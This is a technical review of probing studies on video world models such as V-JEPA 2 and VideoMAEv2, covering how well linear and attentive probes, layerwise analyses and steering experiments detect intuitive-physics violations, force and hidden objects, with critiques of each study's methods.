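Suppose the encoder turns a video into N tokens, h₁ to h_N, each with d entries. A linear probe first averages the tokens into a single vector:

h̄ = (1/N) Σᵢ hᵢ

It then multiplies each entry of h̄ by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p(impossible) = σ(w · h̄ + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b, using videos labelled possible or impossible. For V-JEPA 2 ViT-L, whose tokens have 1,024 entries, w and b contain 1,025 parameters in total.

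An attentive probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one, and learns the weights:

aᵢ = exp(q · K hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · K hⱼ)

z = Σᵢ aᵢ V hᵢ

p(impossible) = σ(w · z + b)

The matrix K converts each token into a form that can be compared with the learned vector q, called the query, and tokens that match well get a large weight aᵢ. Implementations usually also divide q · K hᵢ by a constant. The matrix V selects what to take from each token before the weighted sum. If K and V are both 1,024 by 1,024, this probe has about two million parameters. Some versions add a small neural network after the pooling step.

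### What a probe can miss or invent

Averaging a video's tokens can obscure a small event. V-JEPA 2 produces 8,192 tokens from 64 frames at 256 by 256 pixels. If a vanished ball changes 40 of them, averaging shrinks the effect about 200-fold. An attentive probe can give those 40 tokens most of the weight, but it has to learn which ones matter, often from a few hundred videos.

A linear probe also can't compare two facts that the features store separately. The four-video sets of IntPhys make this limit exact. Write 1→2 for a video that begins with one object and ends with two. If the averaged vector is just a sum of a part for the beginning and a part for the end, then every linear score obeys

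score(1→1) + score(2→2) = score(1→2) + score(2→1)

The possible videos are on the left and the impossible ones on the right, so both kinds have the same average score whatever weights the probe learns. A linear probe can succeed only if the encoder has already combined information from the beginning and end of the video, or has responded to the change itself. An attentive probe with a neural network on top could combine that information itself, in which case its success would be partly due to the probe.

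A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing. Ghorbani (2026) shows this in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* with Wan 2.1, a video generator that works on a compressed version of the video called a latent. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of several readouts of that latent on the 360 development videos of IntPhys.

| Readout of the latent | Single videos | Matched pairs |
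|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over time and space | 50.1 | 52.1 |
| Linear, on a coarse grid over time and space | 50.9 | 54.4 |
| Linear, with the size of frame-to-frame changes, no spatial grid | 53.4 | 57.4 |
| Linear, on the size of frame-to-frame changes in a 4-by-4 grid | 61.8 | 77.9 |
| Small trained neural network | 50.4 | 53.9 |

The ordinary linear probes detect almost no signal. A readout can detect it from the absolute size of the changes, as long as it keeps track of where they happen. Computing that size is a fixed step that needs no training. The trained network could in principle have learned the same step but didn't, probably because it had too few examples.

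The 78% is also an example of how a probe's score can overstate what the probe has found. In IntPhys, half of the changes happen in full view, so a readout that ranked all of those correctly and guessed on the hidden ones would score 75%. It could rank the visible ones correctly by detecting sudden changes, without representing that objects persist.

### Whole scenes and other controls

Researchers have to keep all the videos of a scene together in either the training data or the test data, because splitting them can inflate accuracy. Hristov and colleagues used four versions of each IntPhys 2 video, with the original colours, shifted hues, darker frames or recoloured objects. All four versions have the same physics label, so a probe that learned to recognise a video in one version could score well on another without using any physics. They avoided this by assigning each scene, with all its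 pairs and versions, to one of five groups and testing each group with probes trained on other groups.

Splitting a set of matched videos between training and test data can also push accuracy below chance. Suppose a probe has learned to score possible videos +1 and impossible ones −1, and that three videos of a set are in the training data. If the features add up as in the equation above, the missing video 2→2 must score (−1) + (−1) − 1 = −3, so the probe classifies a possible video as impossible with high confidence.

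A large probe may also memorise labels. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure this in language models. They gave every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can learn them only by memorising which label goes with each word. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. This difference indicates how much of the result comes from the features.

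When a video test holds out whole scenes, memorising labels doesn't help, so a probe trained on random labels should score about 50%. Ghorbani shuffled the labels 1,000 times to measure how well the best readout could score by chance. The average was 49.9% on pairs, but one shuffle in 20 scored above 56.7%. With only 90 sets of videos, a probe accuracy in the mid-fifties is weak evidence of better-than-chance performance.

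An untrained network provides a different baseline. Its random weights still mix neighbouring patches and frames, and a probe can still read some of the video's content from its features. Subtracting its probe accuracy from the trained network's shows how much training added. This matters especially for IntPhys, because random layers could produce something like the frame-to-frame changes in Ghorbani's readout. The early layers of V-JEPA 2 are a partial substitute for an untrained network. Linear probes on them score near 50% on IntPhys, so passing a video through several layers does not by itself make the violation easy to read.

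### High accuracy on IntPhys

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of the three sizes of V-JEPA 2. In each size, accuracy rose from about 50% to about 85–95% and was highest in the middle layers. They used grouped cross-validation, which keeps related videos in the same fold. They also chose the best of 20 training settings by validation accuracy, which probably raises the figures slightly.

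Linear probes on averaged tokens and attentive probes with a small neural network both show the jump at the same depth. The larger attentive probe is therefore unlikely to be computing the answer itself, since the linear probe also succeeds and cannot compare the beginning and end of a video. Object permanence, shape constancy and continuity each show the same pattern when probed separately.

An accuracy of 85–95% on single videos is well above the 62% that Ghorbani got from frame-to-frame changes. It is also above the 75% that a perfect detector of visible changes would reach, so the features probably contain information about some of the hidden changes too. But the margin depends on the set-up. Joseph and colleagues later tested the model with and without parts of its attention disabled, and the intact model scored only 78.3%. Separate accuracies for visible and hidden changes would show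 how much the encoder retains about objects behind the screen.

### Weak or missing signals on IntPhys 2

Hristov and colleagues trained linear probes on V-JEPA 2 ViT-g, the largest VideoMAEv2, and simple image statistics such as colour histograms and differences between frames. They tested the probes on 57 scenes with 114 matched pairs. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Features | All four colour versions | Original colours only |
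|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 ViT-g | 57.9% (54.2–61.8) | 54.8% (51.3–58.8) |
| VideoMAEv2 | 49.2% (47.3–50.9) | 49.6% (46.5–52.2) |
| Image statistics | 50.0% (48.9–51.0) | 51.8% (48.7–54.8) |

V-JEPA 2 leads the image statistics by 7.9 points when the test includes all four colour versions. With the original colours alone, the lead falls to 3.1 points (interval −1.3 to 8.3). The original-colour test has only a quarter as many training examples, which may explain some of the drop. On a separate set of 38 development scenes, the leads over both alternatives were also uncertain. V-JEPA 2's features therefore seem to contain a weak signal, though the evidence is modest. By comparison, a probe on the same model identified which of the four colour versions it was given with 97.7% accuracy.

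The comparison with VideoMAEv2 is not entirely fair, because V-JEPA 2 received the 64 frames as one clip, whereas VideoMAEv2 received them as four separate clips of 16 frames. VideoMAEv2's features for one clip therefore can't depend on the frames in another. By the equation above, a linear probe on these features can't detect a violation that is visible only by comparing the beginning of the video with the end. The 49.2% may be due more to the length of VideoMAEv2's input than to what a model learns from predicting pixels.

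Musa, Forghani and colleagues (2026) found even less in *What, Where, and How*, where they trained linear classifiers on each layer's averaged tokens in two V-JEPA 2 models and the largest VideoMAEv2. They report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen video of one class scores higher than a randomly chosen video of the other, so guessing again gives 50%. The table shows the validation AUC at each model's best layer.

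| IntPhys 2 property | V-JEPA 2 ViT-L | V-JEPA 2 ViT-g | VideoMAEv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 43.2 | 50.0 | 42.8 |
| Permanence | 45.3 | 50.0 | 43.1 |
| Continuity | 50.9 | 51.2 | 44.5 |
| Immutability | 53.2 | 53.7 | 44.3 |
| All four together | 49.5 | 50.7 | 47.5 |

Musa and colleagues conclude that these models lack robust representations of intuitive physics. Their method works for other properties. It identifies camera motion with an average AUC above 90% and unusual events in surveillance-style scenes with 62–68%.

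The physics results look unreliable, though. The best of 25 or 41 layers should exceed 50% by luck, but several of these best-layer scores are clearly below it. Such low scores are to be expected if matched videos end up on both sides of the split. The paper describes a 70/30 split of the 1,012 videos and doesn't mention keeping scenes together. The combined probe on ViT-L also had an AUC of only 25.8% on its own training videos. Reversing its answers would have given 74.2%, so something went wrong in the fitting or the scoring. The study's failure to find a signal is therefore only weak evidence that there is none.

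### Why the two benchmarks disagree

A linear probe needs a direction in feature space that marks violations in most scenes. IntPhys is likely to have such a direction because its plain scenes resemble one another, but the scenes of IntPhys 2 vary much more. Hristov and colleagues found that in the last layer of V-JEPA 2, a possible video and its impossible partner are only about 2% as far apart as two unrelated videos typically are, and that the direction of the difference varies widely between scenes.

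IntPhys and IntPhys 2 also show different events, and every scene in IntPhys 2 involves an occlusion. If V-JEPA 2's features mainly register abrupt visible changes, that alone would produce high accuracy on IntPhys and low accuracy on IntPhys 2.

The probes could still be partly responsible for the poor performance on IntPhys 2. The IntPhys 2 figures all come from linear readouts, mostly of averaged tokens, which are poorly suited to small events in cluttered scenes. Musa and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear probes might find more information. Testing attentive probes on IntPhys 2, with whole scenes held out, would show whether the information is absent or just spread out and hidden by averaging.

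### Solidity and the other properties probed so far

Researchers have probed solidity directly, but no result yet shows that V-JEPA represents it well. IntPhys doesn't include solidity, so the 85–95% doesn't measure it. Besides the doubtful IntPhys 2 results above, *The Invisible Hand of Physics* reports a second set of probes for each property on that benchmark. All models in that study scored between roughly 55% and 68%, including on solidity, where three video generators did slightly better than V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE. The encoders did better on immutability. The study also used InfLevel, which includes solidity and gravity, but its headline figure averages over all properties of InfLevel and IntPhys.

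Separate probe results for permanence, continuity and shape are strong on IntPhys and weak on IntPhys 2. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* also reports that, in simulated videos of a thrown ball, a linear regression on V-JEPA 2's features recovers the ball's starting position and initial velocity almost perfectly. Recovering these quantities for a visible ball is much easier than determining whether a ball obeyed a rule while hidden.

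### High probe accuracy with low surprise accuracy

Probes and surprise scores give different results for the largest VideoMAEv2. Joseph and colleagues found that probes on its encoder distinguish possible from impossible IntPhys videos, with performance rising in the middle layers much as it does in V-JEPA 2. Smaller versions showed no reliable rise. But when earlier studies used VideoMAEv2's prediction error as a surprise score, it ranked only 59.4% of IntPhys pairs correctly.

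In Xie and Alanwar's tests of V-JEPA 2, the ViT-g model's surprise score was right on 54.2% of IntPhys pairs, while probes predicted the answer from its encoder's features with high accuracy.

One reason for the gap is that the probe reads features computed from the whole video, including the moment when the ball fails to reappear. For the surprise score, the predictor makes its forecast from only the earlier frames. The encoder's features could therefore contain the information that a ball was there and then wasn't, even if the predictor never forecast its return.

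The probe also learns from labels, so it can find whatever pattern separates the two groups of videos, even if that pattern occupies only a small part of the features. The surprise score adds up errors over all the features, with no indication of which ones matter. VideoMAEv2's errors are measured in pixels, so errors in texture and lighting can outweigh those from a missing object. However, the researchers supply the idea of impossibility through the labels. A probe can therefore sort videos by a difference that the model represents, even if the model's predictions don't favor one outcome over the other.

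### Comparison with video generators

Probes on video generators do at least as well as probes on V-JEPA 2. These generators start from noise and remove it step by step, and they are not trained to predict representations. To probe them with existing videos, *The Invisible Hand of Physics* ran the process backwards, from each video towards noise, and trained linear probes on the internal activations at the halfway point.

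Averaged over IntPhys and InfLevel, the video generator WAN-1.3B reached 81.27% on single videos, compared with 71.36% for V-JEPA 2 ViT-L. Two other generators, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B, also beat both tested sizes of V-JEPA 2 and of VideoMAE. Evidently, a model can learn features that make these violations readable without being trained to predict representations.

The ten-point gap may largely reflect how many layers a probe can read the information from, because both figures are averages over all layers. About the first third of V-JEPA 2's layers are near chance on IntPhys. If those layers scored 50% and the rest 85%, the average would be 73%, close to the reported value. WAN's best layer reached 88.9%, which is within the range that Joseph and colleagues report for V-JEPA 2's best layers.

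The study also claims that the generators construct the physical signal themselves, since a linear probe on their compressed input scores 50%. But Ghorbani's readout of frame-to-frame changes finds a signal in that same input, which counts against this claim. More generally, generators and encoders can only make information already in a video easier to read, so any comparison between models depends on the kind of probe.

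### Reading force from video

Force is a harder test because a camera doesn't record it. Two doors can swing along the same path while one takes far more force to open. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (Tristram, Killeen and Navab, 2026) trained probes on videos with synchronised force measurements. The videos came from two datasets: Hoi!, in which people open drawers and doors with an instrumented gripper, and RH20T, in which remotely operated robots carry out more than 140 tasks.

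Their probe applies one linear map to every token and keeps the highest result at each time step:

force estimate = maxₖ (w · hₖ + b)

Like an attentive probe, it can single out the few tokens near the point of contact, but it has only one more parameter than a token has entries. The table shows results for the gripper's camera view. The correlation r measures how well the estimate follows the rise and fall of force within a single contact. R² is the share of variation in force that the estimate explains, and it is negative when always guessing the average would be more accurate.

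| Features | Hoi!, r | Hoi!, R² | RH20T, r | RH20T, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 ViT-G | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 0.48 | −0.01 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| DINOv3 (single images) | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

V-JEPA 2.1 scored best on these measures among the models in the main comparison, though it explained at most 17% of the variation. It predicted the amount of force better than VideoMAEv2 did, but the two followed the timing about equally well, with correlations within one standard error of each other. On video from the second camera in Hoi!, which shows the person's view, V-JEPA's R² was also negative.

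Detecting contact is much easier. On Hoi!, V-JEPA's estimate separates moments of contact from the rest with an AUC of 89%. A gripper touching a handle is visible in a still picture, and DINOv3, which processes each frame separately, reaches 90%.

Tristram and colleagues also checked whether a probe could succeed on RH20T by recognising the task and guessing its usual force. Guessing the usual force for each task, without any video, gives a correlation of only 0.02, so task recognition doesn't explain V-JEPA's score. When they trained small additional weights inside V-JEPA on the RH20T force measurements, the correlation on that dataset rose from 0.19 to 0.33. A new probe on the adapted model's last layer also scored higher on Hoi!, at 0.52 instead of 0.43. Video evidently contains usable cues about force that a probe can't easily read from the frozen features.

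## Where physical information sits in the encoder and what form it takes

Joseph and colleagues probed every layer of V-JEPA 2, which also showed them where information becomes readable between the pixels and the output. They conclude that the models don't work like a physics engine, a simulator that tracks each object's position and velocity. Their map of the layers is useful, but the evidence for that conclusion is much weaker.

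### An abrupt rise a third of the way up

In every size of V-JEPA 2, IntPhys accuracy jumps about a third of the way through the encoder, around layer 8 of 24 in ViT-L. Joseph and colleagues call this region the Physics Emergence Zone. Accuracy peaks in the middle layers and then declines towards the output.

The rise doesn't occur in probes for counting objects, classifying ImageNet photographs or recognising actions in Something-Something v2. It does occur in probes that tell shuffled videos from intact ones, so the transition seems to involve the order of events.

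The decline towards the output matters because V-JEPA's predictor works from the encoder's final output. Joseph and colleagues trained a new predictor on each layer of ViT-L and ran the surprise test on IntPhys. Layers from the middle third gave the best results, but even the first layer did well, although probes detect almost nothing there. The new predictor probably learned to compute what was missing.

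The decline may also be specific to IntPhys. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, probed models at four depths on IntPhys 2 and kept whole scenes together. They counted a scene as correct only if both possible videos scored higher than both impossible ones, which happens by chance one time in six. With a small neural network as the probe, V-JEPA 2 scored 16% a quarter of the way through the encoder and 54% three quarters of the way through. An attentive probe did best on the final layer, with 66%.

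These figures are rough, since the test had only 51 scenes. The 16% is no better than guessing, but the 54% and 66% are far above chance and suggest that V-JEPA 2 has more information about IntPhys 2 violations than the earlier linear probes detected. Even the linear probe of Punzo and colleagues scored 39%, which is hard to reconcile with the near-chance results that Musa and colleagues found at every depth. However, IntPhys 2 reuses the same few kinds of staging, so a powerful probe may partly learn what a violation looks like in each kind.

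A sudden rise in probe accuracy at one layer also doesn't prove that the information first appears there. Earlier layers may have contained it in a form the probe could not read, as in Ghorbani's experiment with the size of frame-to-frame changes.

### Speed before direction

To find out what changes at the transition, Joseph and colleagues rendered clips of a ball moving across a floor, seen from above. One set has 392 clips, each two thirds of a second long, covering every combination of eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions. In another 280 clips, the ball starts at rest and a constant force accelerates it.

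Linear probes can read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but direction becomes reliably readable only at the transition. One plausible reason is that the amount of change between frames is enough to estimate speed, while direction also depends on where the change is heading.

Early layers contain some information about direction, but only as local signals tied to particular places in the frame. A probe on averaged tokens can combine these signals with moderate success. Between layers 7 and 8 of ViT-L, direction suddenly becomes readable from individual tokens, and a probe trained on one half of the frame starts to work on the other half. At least part of the transition is therefore a change from local signals to signals available across the frame.

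Joseph and colleagues also argue that the model doesn't derive acceleration from velocity, because both become readable at the same stage. Their clips can't support this. In time t, a ball that starts from rest with acceleration a reaches a speed of a × t and travels a distance of ½at². All the clips are equally long, so doubling the acceleration also doubles the average speed and the distance. A probe that reads only speed would therefore seem to read acceleration perfectly. Clips with varied starting speeds would separate the two.

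### Overlap between motion and plausibility

If V-JEPA 2 used the direction of motion to judge whether an event is possible, probes for motion direction and possibility might rely on the same features. To test this, Joseph and colleagues compared the probes' weights. A linear probe's weights form a vector with one entry per feature, or 1,024 entries for ViT-L. The researchers trained a probe, removed the features' component along its vector, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes failed. The vectors for each property span a subspace.

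Two subspaces can be compared by the angle between them. In three dimensions, the motion subspace could be the floor of a room and the plausibility subspace a pole. Their overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between the pole and the floor. It is 100% when the pole lies flat (0°), entirely within the motion subspace, about 12% when the pole is at 70°, and zero when it stands upright (90°). Larger subspaces have several such angles, called principal angles, and Joseph and colleagues report their average.

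The averages were between 69° and 83°. The subspace for motion direction contained 7–13% of the plausibility subspace, and the subspace for speed contained less than 3%.

Unrelated subspaces would overlap by the same amounts. On average, a subspace with k dimensions contains k/1,024 of a random vector's squared length. The direction subspace has 66 to 136 dimensions in most of the layers from the transition onwards, so chance would give an overlap of 6–13%. In the last four layers, its estimated size jumps to 400 dimensions and the overlap rises to 39%, which again matches chance (400/1,024). The direction subspace overlaps more with plausibility than the speed subspace does only because it is larger.

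This doesn't rule out shared variables, although Joseph and colleagues conclude that it does. For example, a network could have three features: a ball's direction before it goes behind a screen (x), its direction afterwards (y), and the mismatch between them (z = |x − y|). A probe for direction would use x and y, and a probe for impossible events would use z. The angle between the probes would be 90° and their overlap would be zero, even though the network computed z from x and y.

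Brains provide real examples. In *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) recorded 225 neurons in two monkeys as they prepared and then made reaches. Preparatory and movement activity occupied nearly orthogonal subspaces, but a simple linear transformation linked the two. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* describes a related arrangement, in which the brain represents the values of left and right offers in partly separate subspaces. This helps keep track of which value belongs to which side.

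The method may also underestimate the overlap. Joseph and colleagues fitted probes with 1,024 weights per output to a few hundred videos, and random errors in the weights make related probe directions look unrelated. The motion probes were also fitted to overhead views of a ball, while the plausibility probes were fitted to IntPhys scenes. A more direct test would remove the motion subspace from the features at layer 8 and check whether later layers can still separate possible from impossible videos.

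### Disabling local attention

Attention lets each token take in information from other tokens. A layer has several attention heads, each with its own pattern of links between tokens. At the transition, some heads draw mainly on tokens that are close in space and time. Joseph and colleagues disabled short-range links in these layers by setting their weights to zero and scaling up the remaining weights.

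| Links removed | Motion direction (R²) | IntPhys accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 1 tubelet in time | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Within 3 tubelets in time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 7 patches in space | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Combined, 3 patches and 1 tubelet | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Removing attention links between tokens within three tubelets of each other lowers IntPhys accuracy almost to chance but lowers ImageNet accuracy by only 3.4 points. Joseph and colleagues take this as evidence that the model relies on local processing to judge physical events. But the clips have only eight tubelets, so this setting cuts each token off from four to seven of them, including its own. Removing only the links within one tubelet lowers IntPhys accuracy by two points. No condition removes a similar number of distant links for comparison,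 so the results show that attention over time matters in these layers, but not that short links matter more than long ones.

The table gives better evidence than the angles that plausibility and direction are at least partly separate. In the combined condition, direction is almost unreadable, yet IntPhys accuracy is still 61.7%. With the three-tubelet setting, direction remains readable but plausibility does not. This evidence is still limited, because a probe could get some of that 61.7% from sudden visible changes without using direction.

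### Steering the direction of motion

After the transition, many units in V-JEPA 2 respond most strongly to one direction of motion, and their preferred directions cover the full circle. Joseph and colleagues tried to steer the motion direction encoded at layer 8 by changing the model's features. Changing the features along a single probe's direction left the decoded motion more than 80° from the target, about the same as with no steering. Changing them along all the probe directions together reduced the error to below 0.5°.

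Both results come from probes, not from V-JEPA's own predictions. The error of less than 0.5° is almost guaranteed if the same probes are used for steering and scoring, because the procedure solves for features that make those probes output the target angle. The paper's appendix describes a fairer test, with steering probes trained on 240 clips and a separate scoring probe trained on the other 103. Without steering, the scoring probe misses the true direction by 4.9° on average. After steering with 20 probes, its output is 11.9° from the target, and with one to five probes the error stays above 50°.

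The intervention therefore changes the output of an independent probe. But so many probes may be needed only because the features contain redundant copies of the direction, and a new probe can still detect the copies that steering didn't change. This doesn't show that the model uses any of the copies. Researchers could test whether it does by giving the steered features to the predictor and checking whether the predicted position of the ball changes.

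Steering is easier to judge in a video generator because its output is visible. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read whether a ball rolls left or right in three generators. They then chose starting noise that normally produces a ball rolling left and pushed the features towards "right" early in the generation. This reversed some of the balls in all three models, while pushing towards "left" reversed none. A text prompt asking for a ball that rolls right worked 30% of the time in one model and less than 5% in the other two. Steering worked with a separate vector for each token but not with a single vector applied to all tokens, which is a reason for caution about V-JEPA research that relies on averaged features.

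Information may also be easiest to read in layers that have little influence on the output. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* describes an experiment that added noise to one block of a generator at a time and used probes to score the resulting videos. Kneifl and colleagues point out that the blocks' influence did not match how well probes could read plausibility from them.

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports steering plausibility in a small VideoMAE model. Adding the weight vector of a layer-5 probe to every token raised the probe's estimated probability of an impossible video to 1, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0. But moving features along a probe's own weights is bound to change its output. Steering at layers 6 to 11 could not affect the estimates, because changes to later layers never reach layer 5. Alam nevertheless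 interprets the lack of effect as evidence that the relevant representation lies at layer 5 or earlier.

Alam's results are more useful for checking how probe accuracy changes with depth. Accuracy is 69.8% at the first of the model's 12 layers and peaks at 70.1%, so this model has no abrupt transition. The plausibility signal also fades after two or three successive probes, compared with about 20 in V-JEPA 2. Alam also reports a separate direction for solidity, but that label is mistaken because IntPhys doesn't test solidity.

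### Physics engine or heuristics

Psychologists have a similar debate about people. In 2013, Battaglia and colleagues proposed that people have an intuitive physics engine, which uses a compact description of the scene to simulate what will happen. Other psychologists think people use rules of thumb suited to particular situations. Several reviews treat these views as ends of a continuum.

Joseph and colleagues believe their results favour the view that V-JEPA 2 uses rules of thumb rather than a physics engine. They found that information about motion is spread over many dimensions and seems separate from information about plausibility. They also found that the features separate speed from direction. They would expect a physics engine to store horizontal and vertical velocity instead, but a simulator can use either format.

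Their own comparison with the brain weakens the argument further. They note that neurons in the primate visual cortex also represent direction in a distributed, circular code. If such a code is compatible with a physics engine in the human brain, finding such a code in V-JEPA 2 can't rule out a physics engine in the model. The debate is about what a system computes, and a distributed code could support either kind of computation.

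In V-JEPA 2, an object's direction of motion becomes readable across much of the frame, whereas Joseph and colleagues would also expect a physics engine to store the object's motion in one place. Kneifl and colleagues found that physical information was more localized in video generators. Probes performed better on the tokens on and just around the ball, only 1–2% of the total, than on the whole frame. In two of the three models, probes on these tokens also worked well when the background changed, after the researchers rescaled the probes' output.

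Better evidence would come from changing the encoder's representation of an object's motion. If a single change altered the predicted path, the collision time and the plausibility judgment consistently, that would be evidence of a shared variable, however many dimensions it occupied.

### Colour and physical changes across the layers

Hristov and colleagues shifted the hues of IntPhys 2 videos or darkened them, and measured how far the features of V-JEPA 2 ViT-g moved at each depth. They also measured the distance between the features of possible videos and those of their impossible partners. The table gives these distances as a percentage of the typical distance between unrelated videos. The last column shows how much of the possible–impossible difference lies along the four main directions of appearance change.

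| Depth | Hue shift | Darkening | Possible vs impossible | Overlap with appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 57% | 211% | 0.7% | 40% |
| Block 10 | 39% | 163% | 0.7% | 13% |
| Block 20 | 26% | 102% | 1.0% | 6% |
| Block 30 | 11% | 150% | 1.2% | 10% |
| Output | 8% | 8% | 2.1% | 6% |

The effect of a hue shift shrinks steadily with depth, while the relative difference between possible and impossible videos triples. Darkening still has a very large effect at block 30 and becomes small only at the output. Even at the output, a hue shift moves the features about four times as far as an impossible event does. This comparison is uneven, because a hue shift affects the whole frame throughout the video, while an impossible event may affect one small object for a few frames. But the gap helps explain why the surprise score can respond to colour.

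The overlap between physical and appearance changes falls from 40% to 6% at the output, though not steadily. Random directions would give only 0.28%, so the final overlap is still about 20 times chance. Some overlap is expected, since a ball that vanishes also changes the colours in the frame. The chance level may also be too low, because it treats all directions in feature space as equally likely, and real features vary much more along some than others. Elsayed and colleagues dealt with this problem in their brain data by drawing random directions from the space that neural activity occupied.

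VideoMAEv2 shows a similar pattern. The effect of a hue shift falls from 125% to 3%, and the overlap from 35% to 8%. A model trained to reconstruct pixels can therefore still reduce the influence of colour in its deeper layers.

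## What the predictor keeps of a hidden object

V-JEPA 2's predictor usually stops representing a moving ball within about 0.3 seconds after the ball disappears from its input, although the encoder's features can still reveal what a closed box contains. Xie and Alanwar found this by examining the predictor's output at the place where a hidden object should be. Neither a whole-frame surprise score nor a probe on the encoder could have shown this loss in the predictor.

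### Two worlds that differ inside a hidden strip

In the rendered clips, a ball moves at constant speed along a row in front of a textured background. Halfway through, Xie and Alanwar hide the strip the ball is about to cross by removing its tokens from the encoder's input, not by drawing a screen. The rest of the frame stays visible. The frozen predictor has to fill in the missing tokens, as it did for hidden blocks in training.

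Each scene has two versions. In the "present" world, the ball rolls on inside the strip, and in the "absent" world, it vanishes. The worlds are identical outside the strip, so the predictor receives the same input for both and makes a single prediction. The encoder then processes each world with nothing hidden, which gives two sets of reference vectors. If the prediction at the ball's expected position is closer to the vectors of the present world, the scene counts as "present". The experiment covers 60 scenes and repeats the comparison for every tubelet (0.27 seconds of video) over about 3.5 seconds.

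A signed distance measures how clearly the prediction favours one world:

e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖₁) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖₁

Here ẑ is the prediction, and z_present and z_absent are the two references. A positive e means the prediction is closer to z_present. Suppose the references are 1.00 apart, and the prediction is 1.20 from z_absent and 1.23 from z_present. Then e = (1.20 − 1.23) / 1.00 = −0.03, and the scene counts as "absent".

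Those distances are invented, but −0.030 is the actual average for ViT-H in the second tubelet after the ball disappears. The average in the first tubelet is +0.014. The small drop from the first to the second lowers the share of scenes read as present from 92% to zero.

Four comparisons help to interpret the results:

- **A ball that was never drawn.** The strip is missing as before, but there was never a ball. Any "present" readings come from bias.
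- **A box that was never filled.** In some clips, a visible box closes over the ball and later opens. The control shows the same box without a ball.
- **A ball that left the frame.** It rolls out of the picture just as the box closes or the strip disappears. This control separates an expectation about one place from a general expectation that the scene contains a ball.
- **A copy of the last view.** The encoder's vectors from the last visible moment stand in for the prediction, as if the model had frozen what it last received.

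### Moving and stationary balls

The table gives the percentage of scenes read as present, by the number of seconds since the ball was last visible.

| Ball and model | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 1.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, ViT-L | 58 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Moving, ViT-H | 92 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Moving, ViT-g | 98 | 17 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Moving, ViT-H, ball never drawn | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
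| Stationary, ViT-L | 95 | 25 | 23 | 8 | 12 | 18 |
| Stationary, ViT-H | 100 | 83 | 63 | 42 | 52 | 35 |
| Stationary, ViT-g | 100 | 12 | 27 | 10 | 3 | 25 |
| Stationary, ViT-H, ball never drawn | 67 | 23 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

All three models lose the moving ball by the second tubelet, whatever the ball's size. The high values in the first column may partly reflect the readout's bias towards "present" there, which is stronger for stationary balls.

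The models do somewhat better with a stationary ball, which requires no extrapolation. From 0.53 seconds onwards, ViT-H's prediction is closer to the world with the ball present in 41% of scenes on average, ViT-L's in 16% and ViT-g's in 13%. All three do worse than a copy of the last view, which would score 97–98%.

The predictor also fails to fill in the hidden ball when it receives frames from both before and after the hidden period. In one variant, the strip is visible again in the last four frames, with the ball in it. ViT-H's prediction changes only in the tubelet right next to those frames, where the share of cases in which the ball is read as present rises from 0% to 15%. This suggests that the predictor fills in each hidden patch mainly from its closest visible neighbours.

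### A weak trace of the ball

"Absent" does not mean that every trace of the ball is gone. The signed distance can hide a trace, because errors unrelated to the ball push the prediction away from both references and bring e closer to zero. Even the copy of the last view has an e of only +0.105 in the first tubelet. Xie and Alanwar therefore also measure how far the prediction lies along the line from the absent world to the present one:

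α = (ẑ − z_absent) · (z_present − z_absent) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖₂²

In this formula, ẑ and the references are averages over the region around the ball, and the denominator is the squared Euclidean distance between the references. An α of 0 corresponds to the absent world and an α of 1 to the present world. For ViT-H and a moving ball, α is 0.43 after 0.53 seconds, compared with 0.14 when the ball was never drawn and 0.87 for the copy of the last view. The trace is therefore 40% as strong as in the copy, calculated as (0.43 − 0.14) / (0.87 − 0.14). It fades slowly, with α still at 0.33 after 2.93 seconds. A ball that left the frame produces almost the same α as no ball, so the trace depends on the hidden ball's position.

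An "absent" reading may reflect the predictor's uncertainty rather than a prediction that the ball has ceased to exist. This may explain why a trace of the ball survives despite the reading. The L1 loss favours the median outcome, so a predictor that gave the ball a 40% chance of being at a certain place would predict an empty background there. The same could happen if it represented the ball as somewhere in the strip without a precise position. Testing the readout on a predictor whose correct probabilities are known would help to settle this, but the study did not do so.

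### When most of the frame is hidden

Xie and Alanwar tested whether the failure occurs because the strip test differs from V-JEPA's training, in which blocks stay hidden for the entire clip and about 90% of the tokens are missing.

They first hid a block of every frame ahead of the ball and let the ball approach it in full view for 2.1 seconds. One tubelet after the ball entered the block, ViT-H's prediction was still closer to the present world in 52% of scenes, but the share then fell to 30% or less. ViT-L and ViT-g started lower, at 8% and 33%.

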